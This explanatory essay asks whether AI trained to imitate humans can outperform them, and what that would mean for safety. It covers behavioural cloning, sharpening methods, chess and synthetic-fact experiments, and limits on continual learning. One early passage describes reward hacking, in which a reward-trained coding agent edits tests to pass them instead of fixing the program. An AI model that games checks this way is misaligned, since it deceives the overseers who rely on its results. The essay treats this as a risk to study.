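# Can an AI trained to imitate humans exceed human performance, and what would the limit mean for safety?

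## Imitation, performance and safety

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a developer records what people do in many situations and trains a system to do the same in similar ones. The method interests people who work on AI safety because a system that does only what ordinary people would do seems unlikely to do anything monstrous. Such a system also seems unlikely to exceed ordinary human abilities.

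An employer could record every keystroke a good software engineer makes for five years, along with what was on the screen, and train a large neural network on the record to type what the engineer would type. On a new program, the network should do about as well as the engineer, make some of the same mistakes, and be no more likely than the engineer to take over the company's servers. Could the network ever write a better program than the engineer can? If so, would whatever made it better also remove the reason for trusting it?

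Companies have begun to gather records of this kind. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, reported that Meta was installing software on its US employees' work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. Meta's models struggled with basic computer use, such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and employees could help by doing their daily work. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that the company later suspended the programme after workers protested and an internal leak exposed the data. Such records suit imitation, though developers can also use them in other kinds of training.

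### Demonstrators, policies and rewards

The *demonstrator* is the person or group whose actions the system learns to reproduce. A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability, given what has happened so far. The engineer has a policy in the sense that someone who knew the engineer perfectly could put a probability on every possible next keystroke. The network has one too, since it computes such probabilities directly. An *imitation learner*, or *imitator*, is a system trained to match its probabilities to the demonstrator's. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) gives much the same definition, but it calls the demonstrator the "expert" and includes experts that are algorithms or several agents.

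The basic method is *behavioural cloning*. The developer splits the record into pairs, each with a situation and the action the demonstrator took in it. Given a situation, the network computes a probability for every possible action. Training then adjusts the network to make the demonstrator's action slightly more probable, and repeats this over a very large number of pairs. This is supervised learning, meaning learning from examples that come with the right answer, but here the "right answer" is whatever the demonstrator did, and nobody grades the result.

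The record contains only choices, not the probabilities behind them. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis give the example of a car at a crossroads, where the imitator receives the driver's choice, "turn right", but not the fact that this driver turns right 80% of the time. It can learn that probability only from many similar crossroads.

Text prediction has the same structure. A language model takes a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and training raises the probability of the token the writer actually used. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the demonstrators are the millions of people who wrote the training text. A model trained only this way is a *base model*. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) observed in *How common is imitation?* that other systems also learn by imitation. Object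 recognition systems copy human labellers, translation systems copy translators and transcription systems copy transcribers. He wrote that imitation was already "a dominant training paradigm", even though few researchers described their work that way.

Christiano's main exception was *reinforcement learning*, which makes actions more likely when they lead to a higher score, called *reward*. To train the engineer's copy this way, a developer would let it write programs, run a set of tests on each one, and use the share of tests passed as the reward. Keystrokes that led to a high share would become more probable even if the engineer would never have typed them. This training can take a system past the engineer because the engineer's behaviour is no longer the target. But the score also does not depend on whether the system works as a human would. If editing the tests raises the score as much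 as repairing the program does, training may reinforce the editing. This would be *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Christiano noted that defining rewards that produce the desired behaviour was already hard outside simple, well-defined domains.

The line between the two methods is less sharp in the literature. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis count inverse reinforcement learning as a form of imitation, although it infers the demonstrator's goal and then trains a system to pursue it, sometimes with better results than the demonstrator's. *Pure imitation* is narrower, because it trains a system only to match human actions, with no reward for results. Both the hope of safety and the worry about ability concern this narrow form.

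### Measuring how close a copy is

No real copy is exact, so any claim about imitators needs a measure of distance between two policies. The usual one is *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how strongly the actions of one policy show, on average, that they did not come from another. For policies P and Q in a given situation,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) × log₂ [ P(a) / Q(a) ],

where the sum runs over all possible actions a. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and one bit of evidence doubles the odds.

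Suppose that before handing in a piece of code the engineer either runs the tests, with probability 0.9, or skips them, with probability 0.1. The copy runs them with probability 0.8 and skips them with probability 0.2. An observer sees the choices but not who makes them. A skipped test is twice as likely to come from the copy, so it counts as 1 bit of evidence for the copy. A completed test is slightly less likely to come from the copy, and counts as log₂(0.8/0.9), or about −0.17 bits. If the copy is in fact at the keyboard, the average evidence per decision is

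0.8 × (−0.17) + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.064 bits.

That is a small number, but over 100 independent decisions it adds up to 6.4 bits. An observer who began undecided would then typically end with odds of about 85 to 1 that the copy was typing.

The measure depends on direction. When the engineer is at the keyboard, the average evidence against the copy is 0.9 × 0.17 + 0.1 × (−1), or about 0.053 bits. The gap between the two directions hardly matters in this example, but it is very important for rare and terrible actions.

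Suppose now that the engineer would never delete the customer database, but another copy does so once in a thousand decisions and otherwise keeps the engineer's proportions. Then KL(copy ‖ engineer) is infinite, because a single deletion proves that the engineer was not typing. Yet KL(engineer ‖ copy) is only about 0.0014 bits, because the copy assigns each of the engineer's actions 99.9% of its true probability. Behavioural cloning tries to minimise the second quantity. It learns from the situations and actions in the engineer's record, which contains no deletions to compare with the copy's. A copy can therefore score very well in training and still have a small chance of doing something the engineer would never do. An argument that imitation is safe has to address that chance with something other than the training score.

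### Senses of "exceed human performance"

Ten engineers each try to repair the same 100 software faults. On average they repair 60, the best of them repairs 80, and all ten working together repair 95. An AI trained to imitate all ten beats the average engineer if it repairs 70, the best engineer if it repairs 85, and the group only if it repairs more than 95. People may describe any of these results as "better than humans", but they need different explanations. The *imitation ceiling* is the claim that an imitator performs no better than the best demonstrator it learned from. In this example the ceiling is 80, so a score of 70 is consistent with the claim.

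Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write that newcomers are often confused about whether an imitator can outperform its expert. In general, they say, the agent is not meant to find better solutions than the expert, and the methods in their survey that do so add some other mechanism for refining what the system has learned. Most of their reasons for using imitation anyway concern advantages other than solution quality. An imitator can make decisions without the human present. Where the expert is a slow algorithm, a compact network can replace it using a fraction of the computation, and can sometimes handle problems far larger than the expert could manage in practice.

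An imitator may thus repair the same 60 faults as the average engineer, but in an hour instead of a month, and the company may run a thousand copies at once. The company's output then exceeds anything its staff could produce, although no single decision is better than a human one. Whether that amounts to superhuman ability depends on the task. A thousand copies will clear a long list of routine repairs very fast, but speed and numbers may not help at all with a fault that the engineer would not understand in a lifetime, unless the copies can build on one another's work as people do. The following sections treat these senses separately because evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence of another.

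### Senses of "safe"

The more modest meaning of "safe" is that the system does no worse than the demonstrator would have done in its place. An exact copy meets this condition by any standard of good and bad, because two policies that give the same probabilities to the same actions in the same situations lead to the same results with the same probabilities. A large part of the appeal is that nobody has to write down what counts as good behaviour. However, the copy also has the demonstrator's faults, such as an engineer's carelessness.

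The other meaning of "safe" is that the system causes no catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that imitation is probably safe in this sense, and they respond to arguments that a sufficiently advanced system trained to imitate humans would put humanity at risk of extinction. An imitator that is safe in this sense could still be bad at engineering or driving, or write rude messages.

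The modest property also doesn't guarantee the absence of catastrophe, because it only concerns one copy standing in for one person. An engineer who has a one-in-a-million chance of typing a ruinous command each time may well retire without ever typing one. Exact copies of that engineer that together issue a billion commands a day will type about a thousand ruinous ones daily, even though each copy is no worse than the engineer. The speed and numbers that let an imitator exceed human output without exceeding human skill therefore also multiply the human's risk.

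### The trade-off and the proposal to stop at imitation

Most proposals for controlling AI face the worry that a system which behaves well today will behave badly once it is more capable. With imitation, good behaviour is fairly easy to get, and the worry is that capability may fail to grow. Paul Christiano made this point early, in an essay on how common imitation is. The essay appeared on Medium in a series that the AI Alignment Forum indexes as *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, and the copy on Arbital is dated 4 February 2016. Christiano wrote that the difficulty with scaling up imitative techniques is that "they may simply stop working and so be replaced or augmented", rather than that they will become dangerous.

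When an imitator stops improving, its developer usually adds something to it, and the reasons the imitator was safe may not apply to the addition. Christiano suggested raising the limit while still using imitation, by training the AI to copy a person who works with AI assistants.

Michael Cohen's *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019) raises a more radical idea, which is to accept the limit and stop there. Cohen asked whether computer imitations of humans might be enough to form a "singleton" (a single authority able to settle the most important decisions in the world), or at least to achieve global coordination and preventive policing. They would use this power to keep anyone from building a dangerous artificial general intelligence. If they could do this, Cohen wrote, "this seems pretty safe to me". The reasons for optimism were that the imitations could run much faster than a human thinks and that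 there could be very many of them.

In the post's sketch of the training, a group of people live in a house with a computer, which shows them images, videos, audio and other files and lets them respond at the keyboard. They can be happy people who earnestly try to follow instructions. Their keystrokes are the actions, and everything between keystrokes counts as observation. The learner uses this record to pick the most probable policy from a set that includes the true one. Once the designers are satisfied with the policy, they freeze it so that it stops learning. A reply below the post describes the objective as minimising the KL divergence from the human policy to the imitation, the same direction as in behavioural cloning.

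Cohen's sketch assumes unlimited computing power, and he says real life would require approximations. It also assumes that the true policy is among the candidates, which nobody can check when a neural network imitates a household of people. Because the demonstrator is the whole household, a perfect copy would outperform any one member on tasks where the members do better together, without exceeding the demonstrator.

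Commenters soon disputed whether such imitators could be built in time and do what was needed. Cohen himself said it would also be difficult to convince all serious AI laboratories that running a superhuman system is unconscionably dangerous and that they should stick to imitating humans.

Today's leading models begin as base models, which imitate human writing, but their developers then train them with reward, based partly on human judgements and partly on tasks whose results a computer can check. This makes them *reward-trained agents*. Their abilities are therefore poor evidence of how far pure imitation can go, and the case for trusting a pure imitator does not automatically extend to them.

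## How a copy can beat the people it copies

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove the imitation ceiling in a few lines and then look for ways around it. They use "transcendence" to mean that a model scores higher than the best of the people it learned from. The proof needs several assumptions, and each way past the ceiling that researchers have found so far drops one of them.

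### Why an exact copy scores the average

Several demonstrators face the same kinds of situation. For each situation in the training record, chance picks one of them, all with equal probability, and the record shows what that person did but not who it was. The learner has unlimited data and can represent any policy. Behavioural cloning then ends at the average of the demonstrators' policies. With k demonstrators whose policies are f₁ to fₖ, the copy f̄ takes action a in situation s with probability

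f̄(a | s) = (1/k) × [ f₁(a | s) + … + fₖ(a | s) ].

Now give every action in every situation a score. A policy's expected score R is the sum of these scores, each multiplied by the probability of the action. That sum is linear in the probabilities, so the score of the average policy is the average of the scores:

R(f̄) = (1/k) × [ R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ) ] ≤ the largest of R(f₁), …, R(fₖ).

An exact copy performs at the average of its demonstrators. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so at least one demonstrator does at least as well as the copy (Proposition 1 of the paper). When the demonstrators differ in skill, copying the whole group gives a worse result than copying only its best member. An exact copy of the ten engineers in the earlier example would repair 60 faults, their average, while the best engineer repairs 80.

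Zhang, Zhu and colleagues state the result for single decisions, but it also holds for a whole game or project. An exact copy that accounts for everything that has happened so far acts as if someone had picked one demonstrator at random at the start and let that person finish, so its expected result is again the demonstrators' average.

The proof assumes that all demonstrators meet the same situations equally often, that each is equally likely to be recorded, and that every situation in the test appeared in training. It also assumes that the copy samples its actions from the probabilities it learned, without adjusting them. Real copies have limited data, and they can fall below the average when their own small errors lead them into unfamiliar situations.

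### Taking the most probable move

The easiest assumption to drop is the last one. A developer can leave the network as it is and change only how it picks an action. In *low-temperature sampling*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

p_τ(a) = p(a)^(1/τ) / Σ p(b)^(1/τ).

At τ = 1, the action probabilities stay the same. As τ falls, probable actions become more probable and improbable ones less so. At τ = 0, the system always takes the most probable action.

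Suppose three chess players face positions with four possible moves each, of which one is right. Each player is perfect on a different third of the positions and picks at random on the rest, so each is right on 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 50% of positions. In any position, one player always finds the right move and the other two each find it with probability 1/4, so the average policy gives it a probability of (1 + 1/4 + 1/4)/3 = 1/2. Each wrong move gets 1/6. A system that samples from this average is right 50% of the time, as the proof requires. Lowering the temperature to 1/2 raises this to 75%, and lowering it to 1/4 raises it to 96%. A system that always takes the most probable move is right every time.

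The two players who do not know the answer spread their probability evenly, so the one who knows it makes the right answer the most probable. Low temperature thus works as a vote among the demonstrators, even though the record does not show who knew what. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that every temperature below some threshold beats the best demonstrator if and only if always taking the most probable action does (Proposition 2). Proposition 4 covers specialists like these three players.

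Proposition 3 needs only one demonstrator. A driver who knows the way but turns at random at one junction in ten will sometimes get lost. A low-temperature copy of that driver will drive as the driver would without the random turns, and will not get lost, because the right turn is still the most probable one at every junction.

A vote goes wrong when the voters share an error. Suppose that in one position in ten a tempting capture loses the game, and that each of the three players makes that capture with probability 0.6 and finds the right move with probability 0.4. Sampling from the average gives the right move 40% of the time. At a temperature of 1/4 this falls to about 16%, and a system that always takes the most probable move is wrong every time. If the other positions are as before, each player is right on 49% of all positions and the sharpened copy on 90%. A developer who looked only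 at the total would see a great improvement and could easily miss that the copy now always makes the losing capture.

### The chess experiment

The first demonstration of the effect also came from chess. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues started with about a billion human games played on the online server Lichess in 2023. For each of three rating caps (1000, 1300 and 1500), they trained a language model with 50 million parameters to continue the written record of games by players rated below the cap. The training data included the moves and the result, but no ratings, board positions or rules. To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and scored a game as a loss if the model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

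At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always picks its most probable move, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. At a temperature of 1, they did not exceed their caps. The third model, with a cap of 1500, did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

To see where the improvement came from, the researchers used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move by the model with the lowest cap. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%, and the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The gain in winning chances was more than five percentage points in some positions, and these probably decided the games. This fits the idea of a vote, since weak players often play sensibly until they make one blunder, and different players blunder in different places.

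The failure of the third model is more informative than the success of the other two. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 with random errors added, but a player rated 1500 does not play like a 2000 with random errors added. Stronger players tend to make the same mistakes as each other. The researchers measured how much the moves varied in positions that came up more than a hundred times, and found the most variety in the data capped at 1000 and the least in the data capped at 1500. The measurement leaves out most of the middle game, where nearly every position is unique, and three models is a small sample. But the results of a separate simulation were consistent with this explanation. Five artificial labellers sorted points into ten classes, each using a slightly wrong version of the true rule. A model trained on their labels beat the best of them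 when the labellers differed a lot from each other and the temperature was low.

A rating of 1500 is also ordinary club-level play. The experiment shows that a copy can beat everyone it copied, but it gives no reason to expect that a copy of the strongest grandmasters would beat them by a similar margin.

### Specialists, and facts that nobody put together

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) named this cancelling of errors *skill denoising* and added two other routes, *skill selection* and *skill generalization*. To test all three, they took the structure of a real database of facts and gave the people and places fictional names. They then created simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. They trained a language model on short paragraphs written by these experts, then asked it to complete sentences about the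 facts.

In the denoising test, every expert got a random 20% of the facts right, and their errors were independent. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts', as Proposition 1 predicts.

In skill selection, demonstrators are on record more often in the situations they handle well. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer both answer questions on a website. Each is right 90% of the time in their own field and 10% of the time in the other's, so on an even mixture of questions each is right 50% of the time. If both answered equally often in both fields, an exact copy would also be right 50% of the time. But if the lawyer gives nine in ten of the answers on law, and the cryptographer nine in ten of those on cryptography, an exact copy is right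 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. It therefore outperforms both of them even at a temperature of 1, which involves no sharpening.

Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two demonstrators, this can happen only if the one who answers a question more often also answers it better, on average. In their experiment, they divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert knowledge of only 1% or 10% of the whole. With enough experts who wrote mostly about what they knew, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it rose as the experts kept more closely to their own areas. The researchers seem to have scored the most probable answers here too, so some denoising may have helped.

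Skill generalization means answering questions that no expert can answer. For example, one expert may know where a painter was born and another may know who governs that town, but nobody knows who governs the painter's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on the separate facts, along with 80,000 examples of two-step questions that a single expert could answer. On new questions that combined two experts' knowledge, the model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a baseline that guesses from simple patterns in the data. Rewording the paragraphs that stated the facts in varied ways raised accuracy to 37%. Accuracy exceeded 60% when the model could first write out the intermediate fact, but the researchers count this result as selection because some expert knew each step.

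The three routes differ in how they affect the copy's likeness to people. Only selection improves performance without reducing that likeness, because the copy still gives each answer as often as the people who write on that subject do. Denoising changes how often the copy does things. Generalization takes the copy into situations for which the record contains no human action, so a close match in training is weak evidence of what it will do there. A well-read person would give the same answer to the two-step question as the copy does, but that agreement depends on how the network extends what it has learned.

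### Sharpening whole answers

Low-temperature sampling sharpens the probabilities of one token at a time, which can make a model less likely to produce its most probable solution. Suppose that 40% of a model's solutions begin with step A and all continue in the same way, while 60% begin with step B and divide evenly among three continuations. The solution that begins with A is then twice as probable as any other. Yet at a temperature of 1/2, which squares the probabilities of each step and rescales them, the model begins with A only 31% of the time (0.4² = 0.16 against 0.6² = 0.36). Squaring the probabilities of complete solutions instead raises that share to 57% (0.16 against 3 × 0.04 = 0.12).

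Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, found a practical way to sharpen complete answers, which they called *power sampling*. Their program writes a block of text, picks a random point in the text so far, and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps either the old version or the new one, by a rule that favours the version the model gives the higher probability. After ten attempts it moves on to the next block. With enough attempts, the chance of producing each answer approaches a value proportional to p^α, where p is the answer's original probability. They used α = 4. The method needs no training, no reward and no correct answers to check against, but it generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

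They compared it with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The percentages of correct answers below are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter base model specialised in mathematics.

| Method | MATH500 (competition mathematics) | HumanEval (short programs) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
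| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On mathematics, low temperature alone accounts for about three-quarters of the gain from power sampling. The model trained with reward still did best on the kind of problem it trained on, but not on programming. These gains are all relative to the base model's ordinary sampling. Nobody compared the scores with those of the people who wrote the training text, many of whom could surely solve more than three-quarters of such problems. The table therefore shows that a base model can do better than its ordinary sampling shows, which is a weaker result than beating the best demonstrator.

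Work in 2026 made the method faster. *Power-SMC* (Azizi and colleagues, 2026) matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 comparisons while running 7 to 40 times as fast. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used the extra computation only where the model's prediction of the next token was uncertain. As in chess, a few decisions accounted for most of the difference. With the same model, this approach reached 75.8% on MATH500 and 62.2% on HumanEval, and ran up to 12.6 times as fast.

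Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) cast doubt on this explanation in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*. They showed that neither the fast nor the slow samplers come close to the p^α distribution with realistic amounts of computation. A much simpler procedure did nearly as well. It writes 16 answers in parallel and, at regular intervals, keeps and copies the four to which the model assigns the highest probability. With the general-purpose base model Qwen2.5-7B, this procedure scored 70.0% on MATH500, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low temperature.

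Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the sharpened distribution more faithfully. The results were best for a model that already did the task well, while the base model's answers became very short. Each added token lowers an answer's probability, so the most probable text is often a short answer that a person would rarely write. The cruder samplers avoided this problem only because they failed to match the sharpened distribution.

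Sharpening can also make a wrong answer more likely than the right one, even when the right answer started with a majority. Suppose a model reaches the right answer by three different solutions, each with probability 20%, and a wrong answer by a single solution with probability 40%. The right answer has a total probability of 60%. With α = 4, the wrong answer rises to about 84%, because its one solution is twice as probable as any of the others. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found this problem in practice. They had models answer each question eight times and took the most common answer. When they replaced the ordinary samples with sharpened ones, accuracy fell in seven of nine comparisons, by up to 18.5 percentage points. A vote over final answers can therefore give a different result from a vote over complete texts.

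### Does predicting people take more than human ability?

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) made a different objection to the ceiling in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, where he argued that predicting what a person will write can be much harder than writing it. Anyone can make up a nonsense word, but often predicting that word would take an extraordinary understanding of the person. Similarly, predicting which mistake someone will make takes more ability than making it. Training on human text keeps rewarding better predictions long after the system reaches human ability, so the training goal doesn't limit the system to that level.

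This is right about the goal, and even quite weak models predict the next token better than people do. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* compared people with language models, including a 12-layer one about the size and quality of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model. The people did worse than even that model, though such a model's writing is not superhuman.

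The extra ability often doesn't show because a system that samples from its predictions behaves like the person it predicts. titotal, a commenter on the post, imagined a future model trained on every human chess game. It might capture the psychology of the world's best player in fine detail, but it would use this to play human chess, and Stockfish would still beat it easily. The chess models of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues show this on a small scale. Their internal activations reflected who was winning and who was playing, but when sampled at a temperature of 1, the models played no better than the people in their data.

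In other cases the ability does show. Yudkowsky mentions a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. The list's author chose the primes first and multiplied them, which is easy. A reader who sees only the product has to factor it, which nobody can do when the primes are large. A system that matched the probabilities of this text exactly would write the correct primes, which the list's author could not have done from the product alone. Proposition 1 still holds, because it concerns the author's behaviour *given the text so far*, and the author always writes the correct primes after the product. The ceiling limits the copy to what the record contains, but the record can contain answers that people found by an easier method than the one available to the copy.

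Milder examples are common. A scientific paper describes its method before its results, and a news story may give the background before the outcome, so a model that continues such a text well has to forecast. Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, pointed out that if the record of a chess game names the winner before the moves, one can write "White wins" at the top and have the model continue. He argued that a good enough predictor would then play at a superhuman level. Suppose White plays two moves equally often, and wins 60% of the games with the first and 40% of those with the second. With the heading, the model would choose the first move 60% of the time instead of 50%. Such shifts may add up to a large improvement over a long game. But the heading also means that the system copies how people play when they win, rather than how they play in general.

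How much of this happens in real training is a separate question. Jan Kulveit replied to Yudkowsky that a system with limited resources will not use them to predict random errors, and that repeating the process that led to a systematic error is often the way to predict it with the least computation. Christiano agreed that language models would think in ways very unlike humans and could become much smarter than humans in the limit. However, he expected AI to transform the world well before that limit, and he thought that until then much of a model's useful thinking might come from copying human steps of reasoning. His test was to ask a model for the outcome of a news story, and then ask it to predict a person reasoning step by step about that outcome. If the second approach works better, the model is using a human method. The artificial world of Abreu and colleagues provides a small example,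 because writing out the steps improved results there.

Evidence from recent base models is only loosely relevant here. In 2024, a reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* remarked that the question of a model trained purely on human text had become academic, since developers were already adding synthetic data and other kinds of training.

### What sharpening cannot reach, and what it does to the resemblance

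Denoising works only where the right action is already the most common choice. Selection works only where somebody knows the answer, and generalization works only where people have supplied the parts and enough examples of how to combine them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues write that their effect is not evidence that a model can produce solutions that human experts could not devise. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework leaves out what they call "skill discovery".

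The limit of sharpening is clearer on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used power sampling to sharpen Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter base model. This raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%. But with eight attempts per problem, the sharpened model solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once, while the ordinary model solved 408. Sharpening mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time. However, Talwar and colleagues found that very mild sharpening helped a different model solve somewhat more problems when given many attempts, so sharpening can also produce solutions that ordinary sampling almost never finds.

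Zhang, Lu and colleagues also tested power sampling on problems from AIME, a much harder competition, and found no consistent gain over taking the most probable token each time. Power sampling scored 9.6% against 16.7% on the 2024 problems and 13.8% against 13.3% on the 2025 problems. Reinforcement learning roughly doubled the base model's score on problems from four years of the competition, from 10.0% to 19.3%, though researchers still dispute how much reward adds beyond sharpening. A text can be highly probable in every part and still be one that no person would write. Power sampling raised the share of AIME answers that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%.

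The safety of an exact copy rests on its doing everything as often as the demonstrator does, and sharpening changes how often. In the example of the three chess players, a system that always takes the most probable move takes one to which the average policy gives probability 1/2. This counts as one bit of evidence per move that the average policy did not choose it. After 40 moves the evidence comes to 40 bits, or odds of about a trillion to one, although every single move is one that the players often make. For mild sharpening of complete answers, Yang and colleagues give an approximation, in which p is the original distribution and q the sharpened one:

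KL(q ‖ p) ≈ ½ × (α − 1)² × the variance of log p.

With natural logarithms, the result is in nats, which are about 1.44 bits each. The variance differs between questions, so the same α may barely change the model's behaviour on one question and change it drastically on another.

A large distance need not mean danger. Sharpening never makes the system do anything to which the copy gave no probability, and when it works one action at a time, it makes rare actions rarer. The copy of the engineer deletes the customer database once in a thousand decisions, and a temperature of 1/2 reduces that to roughly once in 820,000. Sharpening therefore protects against stray copying errors as well as improving ability.

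The same operation removes good habits that most people lack. Suppose engineers ask a colleague before making an irreversible change 40% of the time, and otherwise go ahead. A copy that always takes the most probable action never asks. In a situation where about 400 of a thousand engineers would ask, none of a thousand such copies would. The claim that the copy does no worse than the people it copies, by any standard of good and bad, therefore no longer holds. A developer who sharpens an imitator has to rely on the narrower assumption that the most common human response is acceptable in every situation the system will meet.

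## Whether a copy can keep learning

Denoising, selection and generalization all draw on what people knew when they produced the record. Over five years, the engineer would learn things that are not in the record, such as how a new kind of database behaves or a better way to organise a large program. An exact copy would learn them too, because it does whatever the engineer would do after the same experiences. A copy that cannot learn would match the engineer on the day its training ended and then fall behind.

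*Continual learning* means gaining new concepts and skills over weeks or years through lasting changes to the learner. Most current AI systems do not do this by default. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that a language model that has discussed a topic with someone does not remember it in their next conversation. In March 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that training by imitation cannot supply this ability, writing that you can't "imitation-learn how to continual-learn".

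### Copying a learner with fixed weights

Byrnes's examples of real learners are the human brain and two programs. The deep Q network, from 2013, learned Atari games from the score, and AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Each program has one procedure for choosing the next action and another that permanently changes its *weights*, the adjustable numbers that determine its later choices. Byrnes thinks the brain works in broadly the same way. These permanent changes can take a learner from random moves to expert play with no expert to copy, as each skill builds on earlier ones. Byrnes does not believe that notes could replace them, or let a 15-year-old skip the twenty years it takes to become a world expert at 35.

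A trained imitator normally has fixed weights. While it runs, only its *activations* change, which are the intermediate numbers it computes from its input (its *context*). Suppose a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, is trained to predict the moves of a deep Q network as that network gets better at the game Breakout over a million steps. The developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes accepts that it could copy the play it was trained on. But the deep Q network would keep improving over the next ten million moves, and he does not think the transformer would, even with all those moves in its context. Its activations alone would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes, each of which depends on the ones before.

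The obstacle is practical. Byrnes compares the transformer with Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every possible computer program and would need infinite computing power.

| | Solomonoff induction | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| What it can converge on | Any computable procedure | Anything a trained transformer can compute with fixed weights |
| What it observes | A deep Q network that updates its weights | The same |
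| Where it ends up with unlimited data | The deep Q network itself, including its way of learning | The transformer whose behaviour is closest |

Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run it and let the weights change. A developer who does that is using the learning algorithm itself rather than imitating it. For people, this means an imitator may copy a person as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying an established branch of mathematics, but it could not copy how he learns well enough to reproduce years spent building a field nobody has written about.

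Byrnes does not rule out that language models could become superintelligent, and he grants that activations can imitate a few steps of learning. A commenter on his post trained a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from each step to the next, to imitate a standard rule for choosing among options with unknown payoffs. The training runs lasted 50 choices, but the copy kept learning correctly up to the hundredth. A network can therefore imitate a learner in some cases. But that rule tracks little more than how often it has tried each option and the average payoff, while a deep Q network changes a very large number of weights.

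Another commenter worried that ten years ago the same argument would have seemed to rule out copying a programmer's eight-hour task, since the programmer has to learn unfamiliar code. Byrnes replied that someone who had read two billion lines of code, which would take about a century day and night, could do such a task without learning anything new. This may be right, but it makes the claim harder to test. Any success in a well-documented field could be due to the training data, so a fair test needs a field the data don't cover.

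### Linear algebra from a textbook

Byrnes proposed such a test as a thought experiment. A developer trains a language model on data with no linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) and nothing that builds on it, then puts linear algebra textbooks into the model's context. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that the books do not answer directly, or take the subject further. A sentence about eigenvectors makes sense only to a reader who already understands matrices and how to multiply them, and nearly every sentence in the textbooks has this problem. A student would also be lost at first, but weeks of study would change her brain until she could read the same sentences with ease.

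The model is limited by its *serial depth*, the number of steps it can take one after another. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, perhaps a hundred. A layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but not what higher layers computed. If the model works out what a matrix is in layer 60 while reading page 10, its first 60 layers cannot use that result on page 11. Byrnes argues that the model cannot understand an idea that takes more successive steps than the stack allows, however good the textbook is.

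One commenter, Alex, replied that models can write. Each written token comes out of the top layer and goes back in at the bottom, so a model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can take up to a million steps in a row. Each token carries little information, at most about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. But a clever model that had understood something about matrices might write an explanation that its own early layers could take in quickly. The activations it stored for that explanation would then give later tokens access to the new concept, much as changed weights would.

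Byrnes answered that the model's notes only add more text to the textbook. For each new token, the model still has one pass through its layers to interpret the book and the notes together. He does not think any text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that was not trained on linear algebra. Adding the notes Arthur Cayley made in the 1800s while inventing the matrix would not help. A person's notes are useful because the person keeps learning between writing and rereading them.

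Alex agreed that the argument would succeed if no such text could exist, and became slightly less confident that it could. But reinforcement learning might teach a model to produce it. A model could learn to find analogies that suit it, write several explanations of the same idea, and notice when one has failed and try another. Alex admitted that current models are bad at this, that training on text might not produce the skill, and that reinforcement learning would be a very inefficient way to teach it. This reply is little help for pure imitation, which excludes reinforcement learning, the most promising source of the skill.

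Alex also replied that an AI might not need to learn so deeply. Statistics, deep learning and computer science already have well-developed concepts, and a system that knows them from training might automate much of AI research without inventing anything comparable to linear algebra. Byrnes's claim about learning could then be true but matter less.

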